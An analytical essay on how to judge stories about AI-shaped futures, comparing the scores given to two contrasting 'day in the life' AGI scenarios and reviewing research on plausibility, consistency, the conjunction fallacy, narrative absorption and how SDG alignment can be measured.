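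In the "Compliance Era", Luna reports 85 percent sleep quality and dispenses medication. Breakfast comes in a packet, and Dana misses cooking. Carbon emissions have dropped, but new rules limit energy use. The electric bus is silent and never leaves its route. Dana works as an AGI ethics coordinator, while AI supervisors schedule and monitor her day. Liam's lessons still adapt to his dyslexia, but the system flags him when he strays from the curriculum. At a virtual town hall, residents can vote only on options the AGI has already approved. Dana's dinner guests grumble about AI and swap stories of small rebellions, such as writing notes by hand. She goes to bed restless and wonders whether the gains were worth it.

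The two worlds have much the same technology. In both, Luna manages Dana's health and an AGI teaches Liam. Their politics are also more alike than they look. In the first story, Mayor Byte also chooses what people may vote on, and Luna lets slip that the city has already prototyped the trampolines for the option Dana prefers. In the flat voice of the second story, that would sound like a rigged vote. Some differences are real, since the second Dana can't reroute her bus and has supervisors watching her. But much of the contrast comes from how she feels about her day. Neither story has a date or explains how its world came about.

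### The six scores

Modarresi Tehrani scored both stories out of four on each criterion and gave a short reason for each score.

| | Transformative AGI Era | Compliance Era |
|---|---|---|
| **SDG alignment** | **3.5.** Brings in several goals effectively, especially health and education. Should look further into downsides such as data privacy. | **3.** Addresses goals such as climate action and decent work, but tends to dwell on harms. Should acknowledge benefits too. |
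| **Realism** | **3.** Mostly feasible technology, but the scented vents and mood-reactive desserts border on fantasy. Only touches on social and ethical questions. | **3.5.** A realistic picture of AGI and of excessive control. Adequately explores the loss of autonomy and human connection. |
| **Narrative quality** | **4.** Well structured and engaging, with vivid details and relatable characters. Raises relevant questions. | **3.5.** Coherent, with sufficient detail and relatable characters. Raises critical questions about efficiency and freedom. |

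The rubric lacks the usual anchors, which are written descriptions of what earns each score, so a reader can't look up what separates a 3 from a 3.5. The project also doesn't name a second judge, and nobody knows whether one would have agreed with the scores. A reader can still compare the reason given for each score with the story it describes.

Realism fares worst in that comparison. The note faults scented vents, which a city could install now with fans and oil, but doesn't mention the anti-gravity zones, which as written are beyond known physics. In its defence, the note gives the vents and desserts only as examples, and "anti-gravity" might just be a flashy name for the trampolines. Still, a rule that a world must obey the laws of physics, like the one in the Future of Life Institute's contest, would have forced the scorer to decide whether the term was meant literally.

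The realism score also combines whether the technology could work and whether the story explores its consequences. The first story loses marks on both, and the second earns much of its 3.5 for its serious treatment of ethics. The scores therefore don't show how plausible the technology alone was judged to be.

The Compliance Era did not win on SDG alignment, although six of its eight scenes have SDG numbers in their headings and together cover all five chosen goals. The first story has no such labels. Labels alone should not earn marks, but the stated objection is that the story needs to acknowledge benefits, and it does so in nearly every labelled scene: the air is cleaner, the bus runs on electricity, and Liam is improving.

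The first story loses half a mark for the opposite fault, too few downsides, while the second loses a whole mark. Modarresi Tehrani's objectives for the project included highlighting the positive side of AGI, which may have made gloom seem the worse fault. Whether it is worse depends on whether alignment means covering the goals, advancing them or treating them even-handedly, and the rubric doesn't specify.

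The gap in narrative quality is easier to defend. The first story has jokes, dialogue and a cat. The second has the better conflict, about an ethics coordinator whose own supervisors are machines, but it mostly reports what Dana senses, misses and yearns for. However, the note on the second story contains only praise, so a writer who wanted the missing half mark wouldn't know what to fix.

### Adding the scores up

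Modarresi Tehrani doesn't total the scores or declare a winner, so none of the sums below come from the project. With equal weights, the Transformative AGI Era gets 10.5 out of 12 and the Compliance Era gets 10. The result changes if realism counts for more:

| Weight on realism | Transformative AGI Era | Compliance Era | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 10 | 12 |
| 2 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 16 |
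| 3 | 16.5 | 17 | 20 |

The stories differ by half a mark on every criterion, with the first ahead on alignment and narrative quality and behind on realism. If the weights on alignment, realism and narrative quality are *a*, *r* and *n*, the first story's overall lead is 0.5 × (*a* + *n* − *r*), so it stays ahead only if realism counts for less than the other two combined. The organisers of a contest for hopeful futures would probably accept that weighting, but a city council deciding how much to automate might not.

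The lead is also only half a mark, the smallest step on the scale. If the first story had lost another half mark for its anti-gravity zones, the two would have tied at 10. If the second had also regained half a mark for the benefits it does mention, it would have won by 10.5 to 10.

Modarresi Tehrani relies little on the numbers. The project calls its stories exploratory narratives, not predictions, describes its estimates as indicative, and leaves its assumptions open to revision. Its findings cover the five goals one at a time, with advice on each, and never mention Dana or her scores.

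## What makes a story about the future realistic?

A reader who calls a story about the future realistic could mean any of six things: that it breaks no law of nature, that engineers could build its technology by the date given, that its people, companies and governments behave as real ones would, that its parts fit together, that it will probably happen, or just that it feels true. Dana's two days each got a single realism score to cover all six.

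An invented scene shows how far the six meanings can come apart:

> In March 2034 Nadia's oven breaks down, and the supplier insists she ruined it. While she shapes rolls in a neighbour's kitchen, her AI files a claim. The court's AI questions the supplier's AI, finds for Nadia and orders a refund, which reaches her account before the rolls have risen. By eleven, customers have bought every loaf, at nine euros each. Nadia tells the last customer that nobody else in town has had any money for two years. Then she phones her sister at the research station on Mars, and they laugh together about the supplier's excuses.

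| Test | How the scene does |
|---|---|
| **Physical possibility** | Fails on the phone call. A radio signal takes at least three minutes to reach Mars, so Nadia would wait six minutes or more for each giggle. |
| **Technical feasibility by 2034** | Passes on the AI that files the claim. Almost certainly fails on the Mars station. |
| **Social and economic credibility** | Doubtful. A parliament would have to let software issue binding judgments, and suppliers would have to put up with them. |
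| **Internal consistency** | Fails. People with no money are queuing for nine-euro bread. |
| **Probability** | Very low. Nobody would bet on this exact morning. |
| **Believability to a reader** | Probably passes. Dough and gossip are familiar, and few people will stop to work out the radio delay. |

Each failure needs a different repair. Nadia could leave her sister a voice message, which is physically possible, and a sentence about ration cards would explain the queue. The AI court is harder to fix, because the writer would have to find out what judges and legislators might accept. Even with these repairs, the scene would be improbable, because a day this specific hardly ever happens as written. Every detail the writer adds lowers the odds, even when it makes the story easier to believe.

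### Plausibility and probability

Nearly every day-in-the-life story would fail a test of probability, so foresight practitioners usually ask for plausibility, which requires only that a future could come about. Some scholars doubt that plausibility and probability really differ. In a 2008 paper on energy projections, Morgan and Keith could find no sensible meaning for "plausible" except as a person's own estimate of relative probability.

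Wiek, Keeler and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, quote that objection and reply that probability and plausibility have different uses. A planner uses probability to prepare for the few futures most likely to occur, and plausibility to prepare for a wider range, including some unlikely ones. Their example is Superstorm Sandy, which hit the American east coast in October 2012. A few days beforehand, forecasters accurately predicted where it would land, and officials sent people and money there. A range of plausible paths would have been little help by then. But no long-range plan based on likelihood would have included such a storm, and Wiek and colleagues credit the swift response to workshops held after Hurricane Katrina, in which the federal emergency agency had rehearsed improbable disasters.

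On their account, a highly probable scenario is always plausible, but a plausible one may be improbable. A plausible scenario must also be consistent, but a consistent one can be implausible if nothing in the real world supports it. Desirability is neither necessary nor sufficient for plausibility. At most it is weak evidence, since people tend to work towards futures they want.

To decide whether a scenario is plausible enough, they take it apart and look for evidence that each element could occur. They rank the evidence from weakest to strongest:

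1. Theory or early warning signs suggest that the element could occur.
2. It occurred in the past, under different conditions.
3. It occurs somewhere else now, under different conditions.
4. It occurs somewhere else now, under similar conditions.
5. It occurred in the same place in the past, under similar conditions.
6. It exists in the same place now, and the writer extends the trend.

If any element fails to reach the first level, the whole scenario is implausible. A highly plausible scenario has most of its elements at the sixth. The full text, also a chapter of Keeler (2014), *Quenching Our Thirst for Future Knowledge*, applies this test to a gloomy scenario for Phoenix in 2050. One element, a rise of three to five degrees Fahrenheit in the extra heat the city traps, reached level 6 because temperatures there had been climbing since the 1970s. Another, a city government that makes sustainability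 a high priority, reached level 4 because Phoenix had never had one but Denver and Austin had. All eighteen elements reached at least level 4, and half reached level 6. Two of the researchers had worked on the scenarios they were grading, and they call the exercise a self-assessment.

The levels make disagreements more specific. Wiek and colleagues suggest that Dutch cycling could plausibly spread to American cities because some Dutch cities also used to depend on cars. Someone who disagrees can say which condition differs, perhaps the distances or the heat, without calling the whole future unrealistic.

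Nadia's morning shows where the method is less helpful. People already use chatbots to draft complaints, so her claim reaches level 6. The shared giggle with Mars doesn't reach level 1, and under the rule that alone makes the entire morning implausible. The AI judge, the story's main subject, is probably at level 1 along with the Mars station. Much of what is new in a story about AGI would be there too, because the levels measure precedent and AGI has very little. They don't show which of two unprecedented ideas is more reasonable.

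Details within an imagined world are harder still to judge, a problem the philosopher Nordmann calls "plausibility squared". For example, whether Nadia's supplier would accept an AI's verdict without contesting it depends on how companies behave once AI courts are normal. But the reader has only assumed, more or less plausibly, that AI courts will become normal.

### Traceability and consistency

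Precedents don't help readers who can't find them. A scenario is traceable if a reader can follow each element back to the evidence or assumption behind it. Kosow (2015), in *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios*, turned this into something a judge can rate. She was studying scenarios that combine a narrative with a computer simulation, but most of her questions also suit a story on its own. She divides traceability into four parts:

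- which future developments the writers considered possible and relevant;
- how they assumed that these developments affect one another;
- how they put together each individual scenario;
- why they chose this set of scenarios and not a larger, smaller or different one.

In a note to Nadia's story, the writer might explain that they considered both human and AI judges, expected AI to flood the courts with claims by making them cheap to file, and concluded that only an AI judge could clear the backlog. A reader could then dispute the predicted rise in claims, instead of only being able to say that the court seems far-fetched.

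Kosow defines consistency as the absence of contradiction and looks for it at four levels. A scenario can contradict itself, as Nadia's bread queue does. It can contradict other scenarios in its set, for instance if automation makes bread cheaper in one story and more expensive in another, with no explanation. Two versions of the same scenario, such as a story and a table of figures, can contradict each other. Finally, the storyteller and the modeller behind those versions can have conflicting ideas about how the world works.

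The verdict also depends on which rule the judge applies. Under one method, two developments are consistent if they can exist side by side. Expensive bread and a penniless town might pass that test, because tourists could be buying the bread. Cross-impact balance analysis, the method Kosow examined, is stricter. Experts judge how strongly each development promotes or hinders each of the others, and an algorithm finds the combinations that agree with those judgements. An expert would say that poverty makes a nine-euro loaf less likely, so the scene would need another development strong enough to outweigh that effect.

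Kosow applied her definitions to two projects, one on Germany in 2030 and one on Lima's water supply in 2040. She interviewed 32 people, compared successive versions of the scenarios, watched the teams at work, and gave marks from 1 to 6. In both projects, she gave the assumed developments a 5 for traceability. The assumptions about how these developments affected one another got a 6 for insiders who knew the method, but only a 2 for outsiders and non-experts. The choice of scenarios did worst, with a 3 for the German project and a 1 for Lima, and even those marks applied only to experts. Outsiders, who include most readers of a day-in-the-life story, could see what the teams had assumed but could hardly see why those assumptions belonged together.

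Scores for internal consistency were much higher, at 6 and 5. Lima lost a mark because, near the end, its team abandoned the formal structure of one of the four scenarios to keep the support of the people who had helped write the set.

Kosow assigned the marks herself, though two informants checked her report on each project. She found that most participants gave little thought to either traceability or consistency. She left out agreement with current knowledge as a criterion to avoid penalising scenarios for departing from the present, but the people who wrote and used the scenarios cared about it anyway.

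### What writers find easiest to get right

In *Scenario generation and scenario quality using the cone of plausibility*, Dhami, Wicke and Önkal (2022) tested a method that intelligence analysts use, called the cone of plausibility. An analyst lists the main forces at work, writes down an assumption about each, and derives a baseline scenario. Changing the assumptions produces alternatives, and a "wildcard" adds a dramatic break. In slides about the study, Dhami and Önkal demonstrate the method on Britain's departure from the European Union. The baseline assumes that trade with the EU will cost more, and the economy weakens slightly. In an alternative that assumes a free trade deal, Britain prospers. In the wildcard, Scotland leaves the UK, takes the oil and rejoins the EU.

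The slides describe the participants as final-year undergraduates at Bilkent University in Ankara, who had 25 minutes of training and 75 minutes to write. They had to imagine that Turkey had just banned all Syrian refugees from entering, and describe as many scenarios as they could for the next six months. The plan was for two trained raters to score the results independently. The published study used five criteria:

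- *Completeness*: in the plan, whether the writer considered what would come of every force listed.
- *Context*: whether the scenario is relevant to the situation.
- *Plausibility*: in the plan, whether the outcomes are properly linked to the forces and assumptions.
- *Coherence*: whether the scenario is free of contradictions.
- *Order effects*: whether the writer traces consequences of consequences.

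Participants wrote three scenarios on average, typically a baseline, a best case and a worst case. Coherence was the criterion they most often met to a high standard. A writer can avoid contradictions by rereading, without knowing much about Turkey, whereas making a scenario relevant requires knowledge and working out second-order effects requires effort. Coherence is therefore weak evidence that a scenario is well informed.

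Best-case, worst-case and baseline scenarios were about equally good, which doesn't support the common feeling that gloomy futures are more serious. The scenarios that participants wrote first were better on context and order effects than the later ones, perhaps because people got tired or had used up their best ideas. When one person writes two contrasting days, differences in quality may therefore partly reflect which was written first. Still, the participants were students looking six months ahead at a single policy, and a writer imagining a decade of AGI has far less information to work from.

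*Measuring the Quality of Scenarios Generated using the Simple Scenarios Technique* (Önkal and Dhami, 2025) extended the work to a second method, again using migration as the subject. The analyst draws a table with a row for each force and a column for each scenario, and marks whether the force turns out well or badly in each. According to the earlier slides, analysts should delete or reword any force that doesn't help to tell the scenarios apart. The analyst then writes the stories and picks indicators to watch, such as trade figures, that would show which scenario is developing. The 2025 chapter uses nearly the same five criteria, with "transparency" in place of order effects, and also looks at whether quality varies with the type of scenario, the order of writing, the number of forces and the choice of indicators. Indicators would also be useful in a day-in-the-life story. For Nadia's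 story, a reader could watch whether any parliament gives an AI's ruling legal force.

### Does plausibility screen out surprises?

People write scenarios partly to avoid being surprised, but they judge plausibility largely by what has happened before. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) argue that requiring plausibility therefore excludes the futures that a scenario exercise should reveal. They criticise the two-by-two method, which produced Joan's library. In a common version, participants choose the two most extreme "yet still plausible" outcomes for each uncertainty. The researchers predicted that people would give the widest range of values when asked for "surprising" outcomes, a narrower range for "plausible" ones, and the narrowest for "probable" ones.

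They recruited 264 adults with university degrees through a website in September 2021. Each participant studied diagrams of the causes behind two figures, monthly COVID-19 deaths in England and the median British house price, and saw the current value of each (2,989 deaths and £264,244). The participant then gave a high and a low value for six months ahead in the first case and a year ahead in the second. The researchers asked one group for surprising values, another for plausible ones and a third for probable ones. Everyone saw a simple diagram for one subject and a complex diagram for the other. These are the average gaps between the high and low values:

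| Wording | House prices, simple diagram | House prices, complex diagram | COVID-19 deaths, simple diagram | COVID-19 deaths, complex diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Surprising** | £174,251 | £212,619 | 39,935 | 10,120 |
| **Plausible** | £100,123 | £82,857 | 4,032 | 10,739 |
| **Probable** | £66,413 | £85,378 | 5,123 | 5,172 |

Overall, "surprising" produced significantly wider ranges than "plausible" or "probable" for both deaths and house prices. "Plausible" and "probable" did not differ significantly for deaths. For house prices, "plausible" gave a wider range than "probable", though the effect was small. Derbyshire and colleagues conclude that people treat "plausible" and "probable" much alike, so asking for plausibility doesn't stretch their thinking as its advocates hope.

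The house-price figures support the case for "surprising" well. The COVID-19 figures are weaker evidence, because "surprising" gave wider ranges than "plausible" only among people who saw the simple diagram. The surprising ranges in that group varied so much (the standard deviation was about three times the average) that a few enormous guesses may account for the difference. Among people who saw the complex diagram, "plausible" gave a slightly wider range than "surprising", and both were about twice as wide as "probable". The lack of a significant difference between "plausible" and "probable" also doesn't prove that people think they mean the same. In a questionnaire afterwards, all participants could distinguish surprise from plausibility and probability, and only some confused the latter two.

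A wider range is also not necessarily better. The experiment measured how far people's numbers spread, and anyone can increase that spread by guessing wildly. The participants worked alone online for about twenty minutes, whereas real scenario teams debate in person for days. Derbyshire and colleagues acknowledge this difference and say that evidence across many studies matters more than any single result.

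Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, proposes measuring uncertainty by surprise instead of probability, an idea from the economist G. L. S. Shackle. Probabilities must add up to 100 percent. If a team gives three scenarios 50, 30 and 20 percent and then thinks of a fourth, it has to take the fourth's share from the others. It could have reserved a share for scenarios nobody had thought of, but nobody knows how big that share should be. Under Shackle's approach, the team rates how surprised it would be if each scenario came true. These ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total, so the team can add a scenario without changing the others. This would suit stories about AGI, where new possibilities keep emerging, although a team's sense of surprise also depends on what its members already know.

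Urueña (2019), in *Understanding “plausibility”*, distinguishes using plausibility to limit which scenarios a team accepts from using it to help people think about futures they would otherwise not consider. The objection about surprises applies mainly to the first use, and even there it depends on how strict the team's standard is. Wiek and colleagues require only some theoretical support or an early warning sign for each element, and they say the least plausible elements may be the most interesting to include. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, question whether practitioners have to choose between the two concepts.

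The two sides are compatible if a team asks for surprising outcomes while it collects ideas, and for evidence of plausibility afterwards. The experiment applies only to the first step. Screening is still useful, because a surprising future that breaks the laws of physics doesn't help anyone prepare.

### Why AI is a hard case

The physics of Nadia's phone call will be the same in 2034 as it is now, but a judgement about what AI can do may be out of date within a year or two. Modarresi Tehrani wrote in April 2025 that nobody had yet achieved AGI. A judge that spring could reasonably have marked down a story set in September 2026 in which Dana hears over breakfast that a company's president thinks AGI may have arrived. But in September 2026, OpenAI's president did say much the same about GPT-6 Astra.

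This makes the six levels of evidence awkward to use. Rising heat in Phoenix took decades to become a trend, whereas an AI capability can go from level 1 to level 6 with a single product release. The level for AGI also depends on how it is defined. Someone who accepts the claim about Astra would put AGI at level 6, while someone with a stricter definition could look at the same test results and leave it at level 1. A realism score for a story about AGI therefore means little without a date and a definition of AGI.

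Past scenarios give reason to doubt some bold stories. In 2010, researchers were often still building the systems that the European scenarios of 2001 had imagined for that year. Institutions can also lag well behind the technology they use. A single software release could deliver an AI able to weigh Nadia's claim fairly, but a parliament would still have to decide whether the AI's ruling is binding and where the supplier can appeal. The software in her morning may therefore become realistic soon, while people judging the scenario may be right to doubt its legal arrangements for much longer.

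## Does better writing make a future seem more likely?

Narrative quality is how well a scenario works as a story. It covers the characters, the conflict they face, the structure of the plot, the concrete detail, and whether everything hangs together. Here is one invented future, written twice:

> In 2036 an AI sets the island's ferry timetable, and fewer boats run in the evening.

> The last boat leaves at 7:10 now. Marit gets to the quay at 7:14 with her father's tablets in her coat and watches the boat go, lit up and nearly empty. The AI dropped the 9:30 in March because on most nights that boat carried four people, usually including Marit.

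The second version has a character who wants something and has an obstacle in her way. It also gives a reason for the cut, which makes the cut easier to believe. But the added details make this version less likely to come true, as they did with Nadia's morning.

### Why foresight writers want a good story

*Crafting the “Myths of the Future”* (Coons, 2019), a doctoral dissertation, gathers scenario planners' advice about writing. Few people in an organisation attend its scenario workshops, so the written stories have to convey the experience to everyone else. Planners hope that readers who care about a character will imagine going through the events with her and start to question their own assumptions. They recommend leaving some conflicts unresolved, so that readers wonder what they would do. The planner Peter Schwartz warns against plots that feel inevitable, because readers who think nothing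 can change the outcome tend not to act.

Coons also describes interviews with 30 people who took part in a Canadian project on the future of forests. Present-tense verbs and the names of places they knew helped them believe the stories. Neither feature makes an event more likely, so a judge who wants to score realism and narrative quality separately has to discount them.

A careful judge could score realism and narrative quality separately. Both ferry versions make the same main claim, so they could get the same mark for realism and very different marks for narrative. Modarresi Tehrani gave the first Dana story the higher score for narrative quality and the lower one for realism, so the two scores don't have to rise together. But some features count towards both scores. Mentioning the four passengers on the 9:30 is good storytelling, and it also suggests the writer has thought about why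 a ferry company cuts a sailing.

### The conjunction fallacy

People often judge a detailed claim to be more probable than a less detailed version of the same claim. Psychologists call this the conjunction fallacy. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, start from the rule that two things cannot be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all, because whenever both happen, each one happens. In symbols, P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

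Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example is Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. Most people ranked "bank teller and active feminist" as a more probable description of her than "bank teller". That can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. People had judged how well each description fitted Linda instead of how probable it was, and the feminist detail suited her.

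Tversky and Kahneman then tried the same thing with forecasts for 1983. They asked some people for the probability of an outcome, and others for the probability of that outcome together with a possible cause. The participants were 245 students and 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. These are the average estimates (geometric means):

| Outcome | Judges | Outcome alone | Added cause | Outcome and cause |
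|---|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | Students | 2.2% | An earthquake in California | 3.1% |
| The United States and the Soviet Union suspend all diplomatic relations | Forecasters | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland | 0.47% |
| American oil consumption falls by 30 percent | Forecasters | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.36% |

The invasion more than tripled the forecasters' estimate, although it could only have lowered the true probability.

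No forecaster saw both versions, so no individual broke the rule. Those who saw only the diplomatic break may not have thought of an invasion, in which case the longer version corrected an estimate that was too low. Still, the two averages can't both be right, and someone who reads a single story can't tell whether it has corrected their estimate or inflated it.

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people naturally ask how likely the break would be *if* Russia invaded. That probability seems fairly high, which raises their estimate for both events together. A causal link therefore matters a great deal. In another test, 58 percent of students thought a man was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the question paired one man's heart attack with another man's age, the figure fell to 29 percent.

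Motives also make an event seem more likely. Students read about a secretive businessman under police investigation and ranked what the police might conclude. Only 23 percent thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. This rose to 50 percent when the description said he had killed the employee to stop them from talking to the police. Guides to fiction recommend plots in which one event causes the next and characters who have reasons for what they do.

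The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has objected that such errors disappear if researchers ask about frequencies, such as how many men out of a hundred, instead of the probability of a single case. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, has some sympathy for this approach, but less for Gigerenzer's wish to overturn the original findings. Judges of scenarios could ask in how many of a hundred possible futures Marit misses her boat, though an ordinary reader is unlikely to do so.

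### Ten likely developments

If a story depends on ten independent developments, each with a 90 percent chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. With twenty developments, it is about 12 percent. A judge who checked the ten developments one by one would find each likely and might well call the whole story likely, even though there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one of them won't happen.

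Developments in a good scenario are rarely independent, though, because the writer has chosen ones that support each other. If all ten always happened or failed together, the chance would be 90 percent. If no two could fail together, it would be zero, because the ten 10 percent chances of failure add up to 100 percent, so one would always fail. The 35 percent figure is therefore only an illustration. However the developments are related, a story can't be more probable than its least probable part.

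Foresight practitioners can reply that they never offered the story as an estimate of probability. The ferry scene is meant to make islanders think about who loses when an AI cuts little-used services, and it would work just as well if the cancelled boat were the 8:45. Tversky and Kahneman partly agree. They write that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help set bounds on its probability, but can badly mislead people who use them mainly to estimate that probability.

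The reply is fair to writers, but readers can still come away with a stronger expectation than the story justifies. Stories are also better suited to outcomes that a single chain of likely steps can produce. A writer can describe a city's successful switch to AI-run buses in one plot. The switch could also fail because of a strike, a lawsuit, a power cut or a new mayor. Each of these may be unlikely while failure as a whole is not, and a story about a single day can't show that combined risk.

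### Getting absorbed in a story

Researchers call absorption in a story narrative transportation. A transported reader pictures the events, shares the characters' feelings and loses touch with their surroundings for a while. *The Extended Transportation-Imagery Model* (van Laer, de Ruyter and colleagues, 2014) is a meta-analysis of the causes and effects of this state, based on 132 effect sizes from 76 published and unpublished articles. The usual account is that absorbed readers argue less with what they read, so their beliefs, attitudes and intentions move towards those of the story.

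But a reader can care more about a future without thinking it is more likely. Two studies from 2026 help separate these effects.

For *The As-If Machine* (2026), Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues built an AI system that helps people write stories about their own lives under an imagined policy. In the first experiment, with 1,007 adults, one group spent about six minutes writing about a 14-month wait to see a specialist after cuts to medical training. A second group read an expert-written story about a girl cured of cancer by a new therapy, and a third used the system to write about something unrelated. The second experiment, with 894 adults, had the same design but was about a cyberattack on satellites.

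Writing a personal story made the risk feel closer than reading the expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. The effects on opinion varied more. Writing a personal story raised support for satellite security by 0.54 standard deviations more than reading the expert's story did, but raised support for science funding by only 0.16 more. The difference in support for science funding between writing a personal story and writing about something unrelated was not statistically significant.

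Absorption seems to have mattered less than closeness. In a statistical model of both experiments, closeness accounted for most of the indirect effect on attitudes, and absorption alone accounted for almost none. Ashkinaze and colleagues didn't vary closeness at random, however, so the model can't prove that closeness changed people's minds. The science experiment also compared a delayed appointment with a cured child, so the stories differed in more than whose life they were about.

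Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) asked directly about likelihood in *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*. They gave 1,654 American parents two versions of 2050, one in which most of the public supports climate policy and one in which most people reject it. Some parents read a plain report. Others read the same content in AI-generated letters, written as if from a stranger living in 2050 or from their own grown-up child.

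The letters increased concern for future generations but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or donations to charity. Both kinds of letter also made the good future seem less likely than the report did.

This looks like the opposite of the Poland result, possibly because the invasion gave forecasters a cause for the diplomatic break, while the letters mostly described life in 2050. A charming account of clean air doesn't explain how the public came to support the policies behind it, and it may remind parents how far away such a life is.

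The finding is exploratory, and the groups may not be comparable. Powdthavee and colleagues analysed only parents who had opened both futures, which left 659 who read the report but 515 and 480 in the two groups who read the letters. If more people gave up on the letters, those who remained may have differed from the report's readers from the start. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that turning a report into a story always makes its future seem more likely.

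### Good and bad versions of the same scenarios

Neither study varied how well a scenario was written. Coons did, using a checklist drawn from her review of writing advice. Its thirteen items fall roughly into four groups:

- *Material from workshops and research*: events that are already certain, critical uncertainties, forces in the wider environment, the organisation's own language, and relevance to the organisation.
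- *Drama*: interactions between the uncertainties, conflict, challenges that could end in success, and assumptions turned upside down.
- *Presentation*: clear titles and subtitles, and consistent verb tenses.
- *Credibility*: internal consistency and plausibility.

The checklist doesn't cover characters, although her separate guidelines for writers do. Because of the last group, a scenario can't get full marks for writing unless it is plausible, so the checklist doesn't separate narrative quality from realism.

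Coons tested the checklist at the consumer goods company in Colorado where she worked, during a merger. One team wanted to know what it would look like in 2021. Its members chose two uncertainties: whether the team would shape strategy or just carry out tasks, and whether the company would find it irreplaceable or outsource its work. They named the four resulting futures Vodka, Whiskey, Gin and Tequila, and Coons wrote them up overnight. She then applied the checklist in reverse to produce poor versions, which were shorter and less cohesive, had grammatical mistakes and lacked subheadings.

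Each of the 165 participants rated either the good or the poor set.
83 were team members who had attended the workshops, about half of them in a shortened one-day format. The other 82 had not attended, and 71 of them came from outside the company.

Everyone then filled in the ITC-Sense of Presence Inventory, a questionnaire designed for media such as films and video games. It asks people to rate 44 statements from 1 to 5. Some are a poor fit for a two-page text, such as the one about almost being able to smell the surroundings. The answers give four scores: spatial presence (the feeling of being there), engagement, negative effects such as headache and eyestrain, and "ecological validity", which is the closest of the four to perceived realism.

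| Scale | Did not attend: good version | Did not attend: poor version | Attended: good version | Attended: poor version | Effect of quality (eta squared) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ecological validity** | 3.67 | 2.97 | 3.85 | 3.86 | 0.081 |
| **Engagement** | 3.40 | 2.93 | 3.76 | 3.54 | 0.137 |
| **Spatial presence** | 2.71 | 1.80 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 0.101 |
| **Negative effects** | 2.38 | 1.27 | 2.05 | 2.04 | 0.242 |

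Eta squared is the share of the variation in scores that is associated with a factor, here after setting aside the other effects. Quality accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in ecological validity scores. Coons calls this smaller than typical, though the usual benchmarks for eta squared would make it a medium effect. Attending the workshops accounted for 17 percent.

People who had not attended a workshop rated the well-written versions 0.70 points more realistic than the poorly written ones. Writing quality made no difference to the realism ratings of people who had attended, and Coons suggests that a workshop may make up for poor writing. But the workshop participants had all read the well-written versions before the test, so those who then received a poorly written one could have filled the gaps from memory.

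The most serious limitation is that Coons could not assign people to the groups at random. Workshop participants read about their own jobs, in stories by a colleague most of them knew and liked, while most of the others read about strangers. Among people who had not attended the workshop, all eleven company employees received the good versions, and only outsiders received the poor ones. Some of the 0.70 points may reflect familiarity with the company.

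Reversing the checklist also changed more than the prose. It could have made the events themselves less plausible, in which case readers were right to find them less believable. Coons connects the headaches with the discomfort that a challenging scenario should cause, but the good versions were also longer, which could explain the headaches too.

### Measuring how real a story feels

The ecological validity scale has five statements, about whether the environment seemed natural, the content seemed believable, the environment felt like part of the real world, the scenes could really occur, and the characters and objects seemed solid. Coons checked which answers tended to rise and fall together. The statement about believable content, the closest to what most people mean by realism, did not group clearly with any of the four scales. The statement about a natural environment grouped with spatial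 presence. A high score on the ecological validity scale may therefore partly reflect how vividly readers pictured the scene.

Van der Maden, Lomas and Hekkert (2024), in *Developing and evaluating a design method for positive artificial intelligence*, measured realism with a single statement. They wrote three stories of 700 to 900 words about AI products that didn't exist: a dating app that looks beyond appearance, an app for mindful meals and a music feature that introduces listeners to unfamiliar genres. They first tried the stories on five people with the longer Perceived Realism Scale, then reduced it to "The narrative is realistic and believable", which 17 experts rated from 1 to 7 in the main study.

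Experts also rated three further statements about the product: that its promised benefit to wellbeing was realistic, that a company would find it attractive to build, and that a company could build it. Separate ratings are more useful than one overall mark because an expert can find a lonely man on a dating app believable and still doubt that the app would help him. Average ratings were moderately high for all four statements, though two experts found the stories too positive.

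Busy experts with three stories to read can answer a single statement quickly. But the statement combines "realistic" and "believable", and with only one answer per story, the researchers can't run the kind of check that exposed the problem in Coons's scale. Someone who gave the ferry scene a 6 might think that ferry companies do cut sailings with few passengers, or might just have missed a last boat themselves.

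## What does it mean for a story to align with the SDGs?

A judge who scores realism or narrative quality has no official standard to consult. SDG alignment looks easier, because the United Nations publishes both the goals and the statistics that track them. But "alignment" could mean that a story mentions a goal's subject, that it shows a target being met, that it shows AI causing this, or that it also counts the harm to other goals. The same story can do well on one of these and badly on another. (None of these is the alignment of an AI with its makers' goals. A story could align with every SDG and still feature an AI that nobody controls.)

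### Goals, targets and indicators

Each goal states a broad aim, such as quality education for all in Goal 4, and has several targets under it. In target 4.5, governments promised to eliminate gender disparities in education and ensure equal access for vulnerable people, including people with disabilities, by 2030. More than 230 statistics, called indicators, are used to track progress toward the targets. The indicator for target 4.5 is a set of parity indices, according to the United Nations' *SDG indicator metadata*. Statisticians calculate a parity index by dividing the figure for one group, usually the one more likely to be disadvantaged, by the figure for another, as UNICEF explains. A value of 1 means parity. If 60 percent of rural pupils and 80 percent of urban pupils finish school, the index is 0.75.

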